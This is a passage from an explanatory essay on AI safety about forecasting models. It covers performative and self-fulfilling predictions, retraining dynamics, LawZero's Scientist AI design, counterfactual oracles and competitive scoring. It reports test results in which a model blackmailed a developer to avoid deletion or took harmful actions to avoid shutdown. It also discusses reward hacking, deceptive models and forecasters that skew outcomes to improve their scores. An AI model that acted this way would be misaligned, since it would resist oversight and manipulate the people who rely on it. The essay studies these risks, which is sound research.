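The second problem, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence, concerns the agent's own future choices. They illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

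Suppose a model learns from players who choose cards at random, and someone asks it to play like a winner. One player in eight plays three diamonds and wins. Half the players start with a heart and half of those win, which is one in four of all players. Winners are therefore twice as likely to have started with a heart as with a diamond, so the model starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. It chooses its first card as if someone less competent would choose the rest, even though if it started with a diamond, it would go on to play two more and win.

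The fix is to collect the games the model itself wins, retrain it on those games, and repeat. The figures below follow from the rules of the game.

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model imitating winners | 33% | 67% |
| After one retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two | 67% | 83% |
| After three | 80% | 90% |

Each retraining doubles the odds that the model starts with a diamond, because a diamond now always leads to a win and a heart leads to one only half the time. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure leads to the best possible play in any game with a finite number of situations, actions and rounds and a win-or-lose reward at the end. The proof requires the initial model to give every action a nonzero probability.

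The experiments gave more mixed results. In one, a small model learned to open a simulated padlock by imitating experts who knew the code. Retraining it on its own attempts reduced a measure of its false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18, but raised its success rate only from 16.3% to 17.1%. In noughts and crosses, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, two rounds of retraining raised a model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83. Its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theorem guarantees that incoherence eventually disappears, but not that it falls at every step.

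### What changes when a model trains on its own thoughts

Training methods such as RLP reinforce the thoughts in a model's chain of thought that led to better predictions. A model that imitates human forecasters might avoid a long calculation because most people who start one make a mistake. If the model can finish the calculation correctly, training on its own thoughts will teach it to start. This training will also discourage invented facts that lead to wrong predictions. So the claim that it makes imitation more coherent and capable is well founded.

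The claim that it does nothing more is harder to defend. The random card players were not trying to win, but the retrained model plays to win because the procedure kept only winning games. Selection among a model's own outputs can therefore produce purposeful behaviour that nobody in the training data displayed. Prediction-only training selects for accurate predictions. This could make a system very good at steering its own reasoning towards accuracy, but it does not by itself give the system a preference about how elections or football matches turn out.

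Training a model on its own thoughts weakens an early argument that language models are simulators with no goals of their own. An agent that wanted to predict text well might steer conversations towards predictable subjects or resist being switched off. Proponents argued that next-word training doesn't reinforce such habits, because the model never writes text that affects its score. A model trained on its own thoughts does write text that affects its score, but with fixed data and no tools, that text can only influence its later thoughts and its prediction.

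### Predictions that a model makes true about itself

According to a 2026 argument, a language model's outputs express which version of the world, including the model's own future actions, best fits what it has seen. When a scaffold carries out what the model writes, the model can make these expectations come true. For example, if it predicts that the assistant will send an email, the scaffold sends the email.

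On this account, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the system holds it. For a person who reliably does what they expect to do, "I will pick up the glass" is such a belief. A goal is an expected outcome that depends on the system's actions, such as no longer being thirsty. The sunrise isn't a goal, because it doesn't depend on anything the person does. This definition doesn't require reward or fixed preferences. It fits long-term ambitions poorly, since a child who sets out to win an Olympic medal may not expect to succeed. The account treats such ambitions as strong biases that other beliefs adjust to fit, but it doesn't include a developed theory of them.

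The main example comes from tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro by researchers at Google DeepMind. The model often recognised that a scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It tended to avoid the unethical option when it suspected a trap, and was more willing to choose it when it thought it was in a puzzle or a simulation. Even when it thought someone was evaluating it, it behaved unethically about a quarter of the time. According to the argument, a system with stable preferences would either want to blackmail a developer to avoid deletion or not want to, whatever the setting, while a predictor would continue the story in whatever way seemed to fit.

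These results show that Gemini's behaviour depends on how it reads a situation, but several other explanations predict the same thing. A person with stable values may rob a bank in a video game because no real bank loses money. A model rewarded for solving puzzles may look for the solution that a puzzle seems to require. Another language model also sorted Gemini's reasoning after the fact, so the stated interpretation could have justified the choice rather than caused it.

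A more direct test would change what a model expects of itself without changing its situation. One experiment came closer to this by varying how the model's instructions described the AI's identity. This affected whether the model took a harmful action to avoid shutdown about as much as changing its assigned goal did. But models learn to follow instructions, and the model may have treated the description of its identity as one.

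The shipping experiment counts somewhat against the argument. After training on the 164 conflicting assignments, the models still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, yet they usually chose the cheapest crew. If models acted to make their beliefs about themselves come true, their stated preferences and their choices should have changed together. The evidence isn't decisive, because the preferences a model states in conversation may differ from its predictions of what it will do in a particular case.

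### Recording who said what

LawZero tries to prevent imitation by changing the form of the training text, a step it calls contextualization. Software labels direct measurements, the results of running code and proven mathematical statements as facts. It rewrites everything else as a communication act, which states that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat becomes the fact that a certain society's website made that claim in 2025, and a greeting becomes the fact that somebody said hello.

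An ordinary model that reads the campaign manager's article learns to write "70%". The Predictor in LawZero's Scientist AI design would learn that she said 70%. It would treat her candidate's real chance as an unknown that helps explain her statement, alongside competing explanations such as her wish to encourage volunteers. A user can then ask separately what the manager would say and whether her candidate will win. This should also make the system harder to manipulate, because it would treat a message telling it to ignore its instructions only as evidence that someone wrote those words.

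Contextualization does not remove the ability to imitate. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would keep all the information needed for ordinary next-word prediction, because a program could query it for the probability of each possible next word. A scaffold that did this repeatedly could recreate the burglar or the campaign manager. Contextualization's safety benefit comes from keeping such imitation out of answers to questions about what is true.

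That separation depends on the Predictor learning what it means for a statement to be true in subjects where the records contain few verified facts. In politics or history, almost every record would be a communication act, and the Predictor might learn to treat "this policy reduced crime" as meaning roughly that respectable sources say so. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the factual meaning instead, because one fact can explain many people's statements more compactly than a separate account of each speaker. They present this as an assumption to test, for instance by asking about the same claim both as a fact and as a communication act, then checking whether the answers differ where they should.

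The assumption is most doubtful when the sources share an interest. If a chemical's manufacturers wrote nearly everything on record about its safety, their statements would agree whether or not the chemical was safe. A careful Bayesian reasoner would allow for their motives, but would need evidence from other sources to judge how far to discount their claims. Without that evidence, the Predictor's answers could favour the manufacturers just as an imitator's would, even though the Predictor had no aim of helping them.

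Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't give a finished method. A useful first experiment would be to train one model on Hu and colleagues' documents unchanged and another on the same documents with every claim attributed to a source. If the second model engaged in reward hacking as often as the first, the attributions would not be having their intended effect.

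### Goals that enter through intermediate statements

Imitated goals can easily enter an ordinary chain of thought. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the model's private reasoning included reward-seeking passages after it was given only descriptions of such behaviour. Once a model has written "we should keep this quiet", the most natural continuation is often a plan to do so.

Scientist AI's Explainer, the component that proposes intermediate statements, has to express them as claims that are either true or false. It could not propose "We should keep this quiet", but it could propose "The ministry wants to keep the outbreak quiet", and the Predictor would estimate the probability of that claim like any other. It can infer the ministry's unobserved intentions from what the ministry does. The goal then belongs to the ministry the system is describing, and the system does not have to continue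 the part of any character.

Imitation could still affect which statements the Explainer proposes. A lawyer can mislead a jury using only true statements, and an Explainer that learned from lawyers' arguments might select evidence in the same way. When asked about the chemical, it might propose five true statements about successful safety tests and none about the workers who fell ill. Labelling the source of each argument would help the system recognise advocacy, but would not discourage the Explainer from engaging in it. Training the Explainer on how much its statements improve predictions would discourage advocacy wherever the records contain the answer. On questions without recorded answers, the habit could survive, as the charter did in the shipping experiment, because nothing in training had penalised it.

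## Whether predictions that change the world are rewarded for changing it

A forecaster that has picked up no loyalties from its training text could still learn to influence events if its developer scores it on events that its forecasts affect. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote a short story about this, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). In it, a machine answers questions about the future, and the worry is that its answers will come true because it gave them.

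Predictions can become self-fulfilling even if no one intends it and the machine isn't searching for such predictions. In a discussion of the story under John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), Demski imagined someone who often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to do whatever it predicts. The early predictions make this person's habits slightly more regular. The machine then learns and predicts the new habits, which makes the person more regular still.

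People have more reason to act on AI forecasts as the forecasts improve. In results Wilson published in December 2026, the best forecasting bots statistically tied with professionals. When banks, hospitals and voters rely on such forecasts, the forecasts can change what happens.

### When a forecast affects its own accuracy

Suppose a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate. The higher payments then make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce predictions whose release changes the probability of what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, changes the world instead of describing it.

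In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the lowest average loss on a fixed set of cases. Perdomo and colleagues let the cases depend on which model is in use, so a model can be "best" in two senses. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the cases it would bring about. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the cases that this one brings about, so retraining on those cases would give the same model again.

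A forecast of a single probability is stable if it is a fixed point, meaning that it is still correct after it has influenced the outcome. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast that dockworkers will strike with probability *p*, and publishing it makes the actual probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The only fixed point is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

If *q* is the actual chance of a strike, the expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the penalty for forecasting *p* instead of *q*, and the second is the penalty that remains even when *p* equals *q*, because the event is uncertain.

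| Announced chance | Actual chance | Penalty for error | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | **0.2000** |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.0100 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 (fixed point) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.0100 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | **0.2000** |

The total simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*), so the only honest forecast has the worst expected score. Announcing that a strike is certain is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it makes the strike predictable enough to more than offset that error. Announcing that there will be no strike scores equally well. The score therefore rewards the forecaster for pushing the outcome towards either extreme, without favouring either side of the dispute.

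Without influence, the penalty for uncertainty would be the same whatever the forecaster announced, so only honesty would improve her score.

### Why a better scoring rule does not solve the problem

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the problem can arise under any strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. Under all such rules, the best expected score a forecaster can get depends on the event's true probability, so a forecaster who can shift that probability may gain by doing so. For any such rule and any probability other than 0 or 1, they construct a way for the forecast to influence the event so that this probability is the only honest report, but some other report scores better. The influence can be weak enough that moving the forecast by one percentage point moves the actual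 chance by less than one.

They also show that if the way a prediction influences the outcome is chosen at random from a broad range of smooth possibilities, the best report is almost never a fixed point, meaning a prediction that is still accurate after it has influenced the outcome. The exception is a report of complete certainty.

How dishonest the best report can be depends on how much influence the forecaster has. Writing *f*(*p*) for the actual probabilities after report *p*, the general bound is

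‖*p* − *f*(*p*)‖ ≤ *L_f* · *L_G* / *γ*

where *L_f* is the most that the actual probabilities can move per unit change in the report, *L_G* is the most that the best achievable score can change per unit change in the probabilities, and *γ* measures how sharply the rule penalises misreporting. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the error is at most *L_f* times the distance between the report and 0.5.

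Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the effect of weaker influence. In one version, announcing *p* makes heads come up with probability 0.6 + 0.2*p*. The fixed point is 0.75, but the best report is about 0.83, which makes the actual chance about 0.77. The forecaster exaggerates by nearly 7 percentage points, the most the bound allows, and improves her expected score only from 0.1875 to 0.1833 (lower is better). So a forecaster with little influence stays close to honest. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated forms of influence, the average distance between the best report and the actual probabilities was 0.10.

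For yes-or-no questions, a suitably designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer likes, but accuracy must then matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. A model trained under such a rule might forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error, and the remaining error grows in proportion to the prediction's influence on the outcome.

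Even if every forecast were accurate, the score could still favor some outcomes over others. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers react to the forecast, and it matches the resulting probability of a bank run only at 10%, 60% and 90%. All three forecasts are honest, but their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A system that chose between them by score would avoid 60%, but its score would be the same for 10%, which probably leaves the bank safe, and 90%, which probably ruins it.

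### Retraining and trial and error pull in opposite directions

Whether training rewards influence depends on what the developer does with the outcomes. Developers commonly fit the next model to the outcomes as if earlier forecasts had not affected them. If the newspaper first publishes its model's forecast of a 90% chance of a strike, strikes follow 74% of the time. The next version forecasts 74%, and once that is published, strikes follow 64.4% of the time. The gap between the forecast and 50% shrinks by two-fifths each round, so the forecasts converge to 50%, the fixed point at which strikes happen as often as forecast.

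Trial and error on the live score moves the forecast the other way. Suppose the model announces a 60% chance of the strike, which makes the actual chance 56%. Training that treats outcomes as given lowers the forecast, because the expected score worsens by 0.08 per unit increase in the forecast. But a higher forecast also makes the strike more predictable, which improves the score by 0.12 per unit. Trial and error picks up both effects, a net improvement of 0.04 per unit, so it raises the forecast until it reaches 100%. If the forecast had started just below 50%, it would have fallen to zero.

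Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if small changes in the model have only small effects on the world and the loss function is suitably curved. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. When there are several fixed points, the result depends on the starting point. In the bank example, retraining from any forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and from any forecast above 60% to 90%. An early model that was slightly too pessimistic could therefore ruin the bank, even though no part of the process is aimed at that outcome.

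### What live scores would teach a chain of thought

The gradient that trains a chain of thought has a thought term, which works like trial and error on the live score, and a prediction term, which works like retraining.

Suppose one of the model's lines of thought about the strike ends in a forecast of 90% and another ends in 50%. If the newspaper publishes each forecast and the developer scores each thought on what happens next, their expected Brier scores are 0.218 and 0.25, where lower is better. The thought term therefore makes the overconfident thought more common. The prediction term treats outcomes as given, so it lowers the 90% forecast towards 74%, which is how often a strike follows that forecast.

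That correction would be missing or weaker in some current methods. RLP omits the prediction term, and Reinforcement Pre-Training reinforces guesses as well as thoughts by trial and error. Developers have used both on recorded text, which predictions cannot change, but using them on live events would reward influencing those events. Even a complete prediction term would not protect the bank. If thinking about panic leads to an honest forecast of 90%, and more balanced thinking leads to an honest forecast of 60%, the thought term favours thinking about panic.

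A model could do this without understanding its influence, by acquiring a habit of overconfidence. But that habit would lower its score on questions that its forecasts do not affect, such as tomorrow's weather. A model trained on both kinds of question would score best if it recognised when people were going to act on its forecast and exaggerated only then. Training would therefore favour a goal-directed disposition, because the model's answer would depend on the effects of releasing it.

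Developers can remove much of the pressure to make forecasts that influence outcomes by discarding the published forecast's score and training only on the others. They usually sample several thoughts per question, but a newspaper can publish only one forecast, so each remaining thought is scored on how well its forecast matches an outcome it did not affect.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

A developer who avoids trial and error on live scores might still reward influence by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests in which a learner could improve its score either as intended or by changing its own future data. They call an incentive hidden if the learner does not act on it.

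In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best immediate prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. A learner passes the test if it doesn't give up accuracy now to gain it later. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent on their current error passed.

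Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. The measure of success stayed the same, and each learner still trained only on its current error. But learners that happened to predict high numbers had easier data, scored better and spread through the population, and large populations often failed the test.

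A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. The developer wants the learner to consider only the current round, so the learner should always defect. Population-based training again produced learners that cooperated. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, also produced cooperation in three of five runs, without any outer loop. A learner that had just cooperated usually cooperated again, so it credited its current move with the reward for its previous one.

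The third experiment simulated a news service that predicts which articles users will click. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations came back less often. Population-based training improved accuracy, but it also changed users' interests more and narrowed the audience faster. These effects appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that more capable learners are more likely to find such an incentive.

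Krueger and colleagues moved learners between separate copies of the environment, so that any benefit from a learner's influence on one copy went to the learner that replaced it there. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests but did not work for the news service.

An AI company creates an outer loop of this kind when it compares saved versions of a forecaster by their live results and keeps the best. LawZero's requirement of consequence-invariance forbids this. But customers may create a similar loop by moving to whichever forecaster has the best public record. If part of that record comes from predictions that influenced their own outcomes, customers are selecting for influence even when every developer follows the requirement.

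### Whether a model trained on old records would seek influence

In the discussion of Demski's story, Lukas Finnveden argued that if models' predictions affect the data used to score them, training would select models that find self-fulfilling predictions. He thought a model trained only on data it could not affect, and then frozen, would probably not behave this way.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, is less confident about the frozen model and lists ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence without being directly rewarded for it in training. For example, it could learn to search for the prediction with the best expected score. On recorded data, this search finds the most accurate prediction. After release, the same search could find a different prediction that scores better because of its effect on readers.

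Past forecasts may not reveal the problem. If the newspaper always announces a 50% chance of a strike and strikes follow half the time, its record looks perfect and gives no sign that the announcements mattered. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes even when no efficient test can distinguish its predictions from the truth. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performative Learning Theory* that good results on the people a developer can observe may also be misleading. For example, an app's existing users may fulfil its predictions while the wider public does the opposite.

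*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervening on predictions to detect their influence. In the strike example, the newspaper could announce 30% for some ports and 70% for similar ones. Strikes would follow 38% of the time in the first group and 62% in the second, which would reveal the forecasts' effect. But the newspaper would have to publish forecasts it knew to be wrong.

Such a test shows whether forecasts influence events, but not whether a model uses that influence. Krueger and colleagues studied small learners in invented settings, so their work doesn't settle how a language model would behave if told that its forecasts mattered. An experiment could test this by giving a model records of past strikes and telling it either that a newspaper will print its forecast or that nobody will see the forecast until after the outcome. Suppose the chance of a strike is 35% when nothing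 is printed. A model that ignores its influence would forecast 35% in both cases. If told that the forecast will be printed, a model that honestly accounts for its influence would forecast 50%, and one that maximizes its score would forecast close to 0% or 100%.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

An early remedy was to score an AI only on answers that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call such an AI a counterfactual oracle. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a design in which a separate part of the system occasionally hides the oracle's answer from its users. The design uses these occasions to make the oracle always give the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. The oracle doesn't know in advance which answers will be hidden, so it has to treat every question the same way.

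In the strike example, the oracle would give a 35% chance of a strike. Printing that forecast in the newspaper would raise the chance to 41%, so the forecast would be wrong about the world in which people read it. This is an advantage for warnings. If an oracle predicts that a flood will kill hundreds of people who have heard no warning, the prediction can prompt them to leave, which would prevent the deaths. *Counterfactual Planning* notes that predictions of future risks ought to be self-defeating in this way.

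For many other questions, people need to know what will happen after they read the forecast, and a counterfactual oracle cannot predict that. Training is also slow, because if the system hides one answer in a hundred, only one forecast in a hundred produces usable training data. One flood warning in a hundred would also never arrive. *Counterfactual Planning* suggests a version that hides answers only inside the AI's model of the world. This avoids withholding real warnings but makes the protection depend on how good that model is. In either version, hiding the answer does not prevent effects the system has before it answers, for instance through its tool calls.

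Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry, which leaves little room for persuasive text. But it does not prevent a self-fulfilling forecast, since a single number from the newspaper's AI can cause a strike.

### Predictors that compete

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response to a forecast. Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. For a certain type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for such a patient can be right, because any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. Retraining would make the forecast swing between 20% and 90%. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is 70%, which is just low enough that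 the patient gets no extra care.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choose the treatment with the lower forecast risk. Neither forecast can then affect its own accuracy, because the question already specifies the treatment. However, the hospital sees the result of only the treatment it chooses, and the predictor can influence that choice. If the predictor answers honestly, the patient gets extra care and the predictor's expected Brier score is 0.16. If it claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds extra care, and the predictor's expected score improves to 0.09 because its 90% forecast for that case is accurate. The false forecast doesn't worsen the score, because nobody finds out what would have happened with extra care.

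Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this for a single predictor if the hospital always picks the treatment that looks best. Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each by how much it beats the others. Suppose there are two, and both forecast that extra care would raise the risk to 95%. The hospital withholds it, both correctly forecast a 90% risk without it, and neither gains anything. If one instead forecasts the true risk with extra care, 20%, and the hospital acts on the most favourable forecast, the patient gets extra care. That predictor's expected Brier score is 0.16 and the other's is about 0.72. Lower is better, so the accurate predictor wins by 0.56.

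A predictor no longer gains by making the patient's outcome more predictable, because doing so helps both predictors equally. Hudson proves that, in equilibrium, the hospital chooses the treatment it would prefer if it knew the true risks, and the predictors give honest predictions about that treatment. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve that result, so developers are unlikely to get the benefit by accident.

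Hudson tested the idea on small networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. Training deliberately let the networks learn from their influence on the decision. With ordinary scoring, they became more accurate about the actions taken but much less accurate about all actions together, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving. When networks had already learned to manipulate decisions, one form of competitive scoring eliminated this behavior faster than training that removed the reward for influence.

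The proofs assume that all the predictors know the same things, including the true probabilities. Real predictors trained on similar data may share a mistaken belief that extra care is harmful, and then neither has a reason to correct the other. The list of actions also has to cover the ways people might respond. Hudson notes that predictions used to choose between restaurants could still influence what the person orders. Dividing actions more finely helps, and Hudson shows that the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, so about ten comparisons could narrow down a thousand actions. The method suits a hospital with a few treatments better than a newspaper with a million readers, because nobody chooses the readers' reactions from a list.

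### Released predictions as interventions

LawZero's design would let the Predictor forecast the effects of its own answers without training it on them. Bengio and colleagues treat each released prediction as an intervention, an action from outside the chain of causes being modelled. If a newspaper announces a 90% chance of a bank run, a reader may take the forecast as evidence that the bank was already in trouble. The Predictor must not draw that conclusion from its own announcement. It may change its estimate of what customers will do next, but not of the state of the bank's accounts beforehand.

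The scaffold can then look for a fixed point. It gets the predicted chance of a bank run if it announced 10%, 20% and so on, and checks which announcements match their predictions. If several match, it must choose by rules written in code that people can inspect, whereas trial and error would leave the choice hidden in the Predictor's weights. If the rule is to take the match with the lowest predicted harm, the scaffold would announce 10% in the bank example.

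Where no fixed point exists, Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can release the prediction that comes closest to being one. In the intensive care unit, a forecast of 70% misses the resulting risk by 20 points, while any forecast that leads to extra care misses by more than 50. The scaffold would therefore release the 70% forecast, and the patient would not get extra care. The guardrail might not block this forecast, because it checks only whether an answer is more harmful than giving no answer, and giving no answer might not lead to extra care either. A rule that prioritized reducing predicted harm would avoid this outcome by releasing a less accurate forecast. Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care would also avoid it, provided that the Predictor had no incentive to distort them.

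The outcomes of released predictions can also become training data. Bengio and colleagues exclude them from the current training run but allow developers to record them for the next one. Over several generations, this amounts to repeated retraining, which doesn't reward influence but could still settle on a harmful fixed point because of where it started.

Consequence-invariance does not rule out all steering. In LawZero's example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, the symmetry requirement still permits a Predictor to steer the number strongly towards zero. If the Predictor always announces a 3/4 chance of moving towards zero, that becomes the true chance, so every forecast is correct. A number that starts at 100 will then reach zero in about 200 steps on average, and afterwards spend about 78% of its time within one step of zero.

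Bengio and colleagues also describe a version in which the number moves around a circle from a random starting position. A Predictor that satisfies the symmetry requirement cannot steer towards any particular position, because no position on the circle is special. Real outcomes may be more like zero on the line. In a country with two evenly matched parties, exchanging the parties turns a lead for one into a lead for the other but leaves a tie unchanged. A Predictor that nudged every election towards a tie could therefore satisfy the symmetry requirement.

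Under live scoring, training could reward steering towards zero, because forecasts of 3/4 have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, which is better than the 0.25 expected for forecasts of 1/2. LawZero's training uses only recorded data and would not reward this steering, so it would have to arise for some other reason.

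## Whether a predictor that reviews itself will weigh its own effects

When a developer trains a system only on recorded answers, training doesn't reward a forecast for changing events. But steering could still come from the way the system checks its work. It may predict what would happen if it gave a draft answer, and then change the answer because of that prediction. In 2019, two years before he distinguished prediction from postdiction, Byrnes described how this could happen.

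### An answer rejected for its aftermath

Suppose health officials ask a predictor to complete the sentence "The source of the outbreak is", and will publish whatever it writes. The predictor samples its answer, so its chance of naming each possible source equals the probability it assigns to that source. Its draft gives a probability of 0.6 that the town reservoir is the source and 0.05 that shops will run out of bottled water this week. During its review, it calculates that if it names the reservoir, the probability of shops running out will be 0.9.

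These numbers are inconsistent. If the system names the reservoir 60% of the time, the chance of a shortage is at least 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. The system should raise the probability of a shortage and leave the reservoir's probability at 0.6, because an announcement cannot change whether the water was already contaminated. If it wrongly kept the probability of a shortage at 0.05, it would have to cut the reservoir's to at most 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. It would then hardly ever name the most likely source, because of how people would react to hearing it.

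An answer corrected in this way depends on its consequences even when the evidence stays the same.

| Chance that naming the reservoir causes a shortage | Highest probability the wrong correction allows for the reservoir |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 (no change) |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.056 |

This meets the definition of a goal-directed disposition, although nobody gave the system the goal of preventing panic buying. The error favours whatever the system already expected, so it mostly suppresses answers with surprising consequences, in this case a warning. Byrnes said he was unsure what goal such a system would be pursuing and kept changing his mind about it.

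He also gave a stranger example, in which the system compares whole continuations of a text and writes the most probable one. Suppose an ordinary sentence has 21 words, each with a probability of 0.1, for a total of 10⁻²¹. Another continuation begins with a plea to the operators to feed the system nothing but zeros. The plea has a probability of only 10⁻⁹, but if the system predicts that the plea will work, it may give each of the next 20 zeros a probability of 0.95. The plea and the zeros together then have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, far higher than that of the ordinary sentence.

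One reader pointed out the flaw in this reasoning. A vast number of other sentences begin with the same ordinary word, and their probabilities add up to 0.1. A system that samples one word at a time therefore writes that word with probability 0.1 but begins the plea with probability 10⁻⁹. A predictable aftermath doesn't make the plea more likely, because the probabilities of everything that could follow the plea always add up to one.

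Byrnes agreed but expected practical systems to take shortcuts that break this rule. A model takes such a shortcut when it generates two or three scenarios in its chain of thought and picks the most convincing one.

### Whether training would remove the error

The same reader argued that gradient descent would penalise the error. If a system predicts a law about potatoes and the record shows a law about corn, training makes "corn" more probable, regardless of what effects either prediction might have had. In the outbreak example, suppose reservoirs were the cause in 60% of similar recorded cases. Cutting the probability from 0.6 to 0.056 would raise the expected log loss from 0.67 to 1.76, so training would make this kind of review less common.

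Byrnes replied that the error could be a side effect of habits that do improve predictions. One such habit is using the longer passage that the next word seems to belong to when predicting that word. Similarly, a television viewer who recognises the start of a commercial break can better predict the next frame, and has also predicted the next few minutes.

Another useful habit closely resembles the error. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a contaminated reservoir would have sent patients to the nearest hospital, and a 5% chance that any other source would have done so. If the hospital has seen no patients, the probability that the reservoir is to blame should fall from 60% to 14%. Here, too, the system works out what would follow from an answer and lowers the answer's probability because that consequence seems to be missing. But the patients would result from the contamination, whereas the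 shortage would result from the announcement. Training on recorded outbreaks rewards the sound check, but it penalises the unsound one only if the system makes that error during training.

A system might not make this error while training on old outbreaks. Nobody publishes its answers about them, so a system that knew this would have no announcement to account for. The error could first appear when the system believed that people would read its answers, and training on fixed data would not have corrected it. Hudson likewise warns that a model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once it is in use and knows that it can influence the outcome.

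By 2021, Byrnes saw the error as one of many imperfect reasoning habits that would be common early in training and fade as the system learned to monitor its own thinking. That is plausible for errors that show up in training. Whether other errors fade depends on how well the system generalises from the ones training corrected.

LawZero's design rules out the wrong correction because the Predictor must treat its released answers as interventions, which cannot change its beliefs about the past. The results of simulating an answer's effects must not change the Predictor's weights during training or its predictions in use. To teach the Predictor to treat its answers this way, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. A developer could test the Predictor by asking how likely the reservoir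 is to be the source, with and without stipulating the announcement, and checking that the two answers match.

The requirement is hardest to meet when the system does not know the reasons for its own beliefs. Byrnes noted that a system might find something improbable without being able to tell why. It might then have no way to decide which of two conflicting beliefs to revise.

### Effects inside the computation and outside it

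In his 2021 post, Byrnes tried to find a more general reason why predictors trained on fixed data would not steer the world. Each step of a computation affects later steps, and it also affects things outside the computation, such as the temperature of the chip or what somebody reads on a screen. The effects on later steps would be the same if the program ran encrypted in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean.

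Every step has some outside effects, so Byrnes asked whether those effects help explain why the step is there. A butterfly flapping its wings in Mexico may set off a tornado in Kansas, but the tornado does not explain why butterflies flap their wings.

Byrnes argued that training on fixed data rewards steps only for their inside effects. He expected inner optimizers to form, because searching for a good way to process the data improves predictions. If such a search used an imperfect standard, the system would make some bad guesses until training corrected them, which he considered a capability problem, not a safety problem. In his view, training favours a trait if a little of it improves the score and more improves it further. Training would therefore favour skill at searching but not taking account of outside effects, because the first small step towards doing so gains nothing.

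He called this a low-confidence hunch. He was much more confident that a model would be safe if it took every step only for inside reasons. He thought that, apart from freak accidents, such a model would not take over other computers or resist being switched off.

Byrnes also raised difficulties for his own argument. Some people believe they live in a computer simulation and try to influence whoever is running it. Anyone running such a simulation would see a process that had only ever dealt with its own world suddenly seem to reach outside it. Byrnes thought this was a smaller step for people than for a predictor, since people already choose actions for their effects on the world. But a predictor that simulated one of these people in enough detail might carry out that person's plan.

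The hunch also assumes training by backpropagation. Trial and error on sampled thoughts could reinforce an effect on the outside world that happened to improve the recorded score, just as it could reinforce tampering with stored answers.

### Which kind of predictor is simpler

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on inner optimizers, replied that a model could have outside aims even if training never rewarded them. He was most concerned about deceptive models, which perform well in training to further some other aim. He expected training to find such models mainly because they are simple. An aim that a model has because it was the simplest way to solve the training problem can still lead the model to cause great harm.

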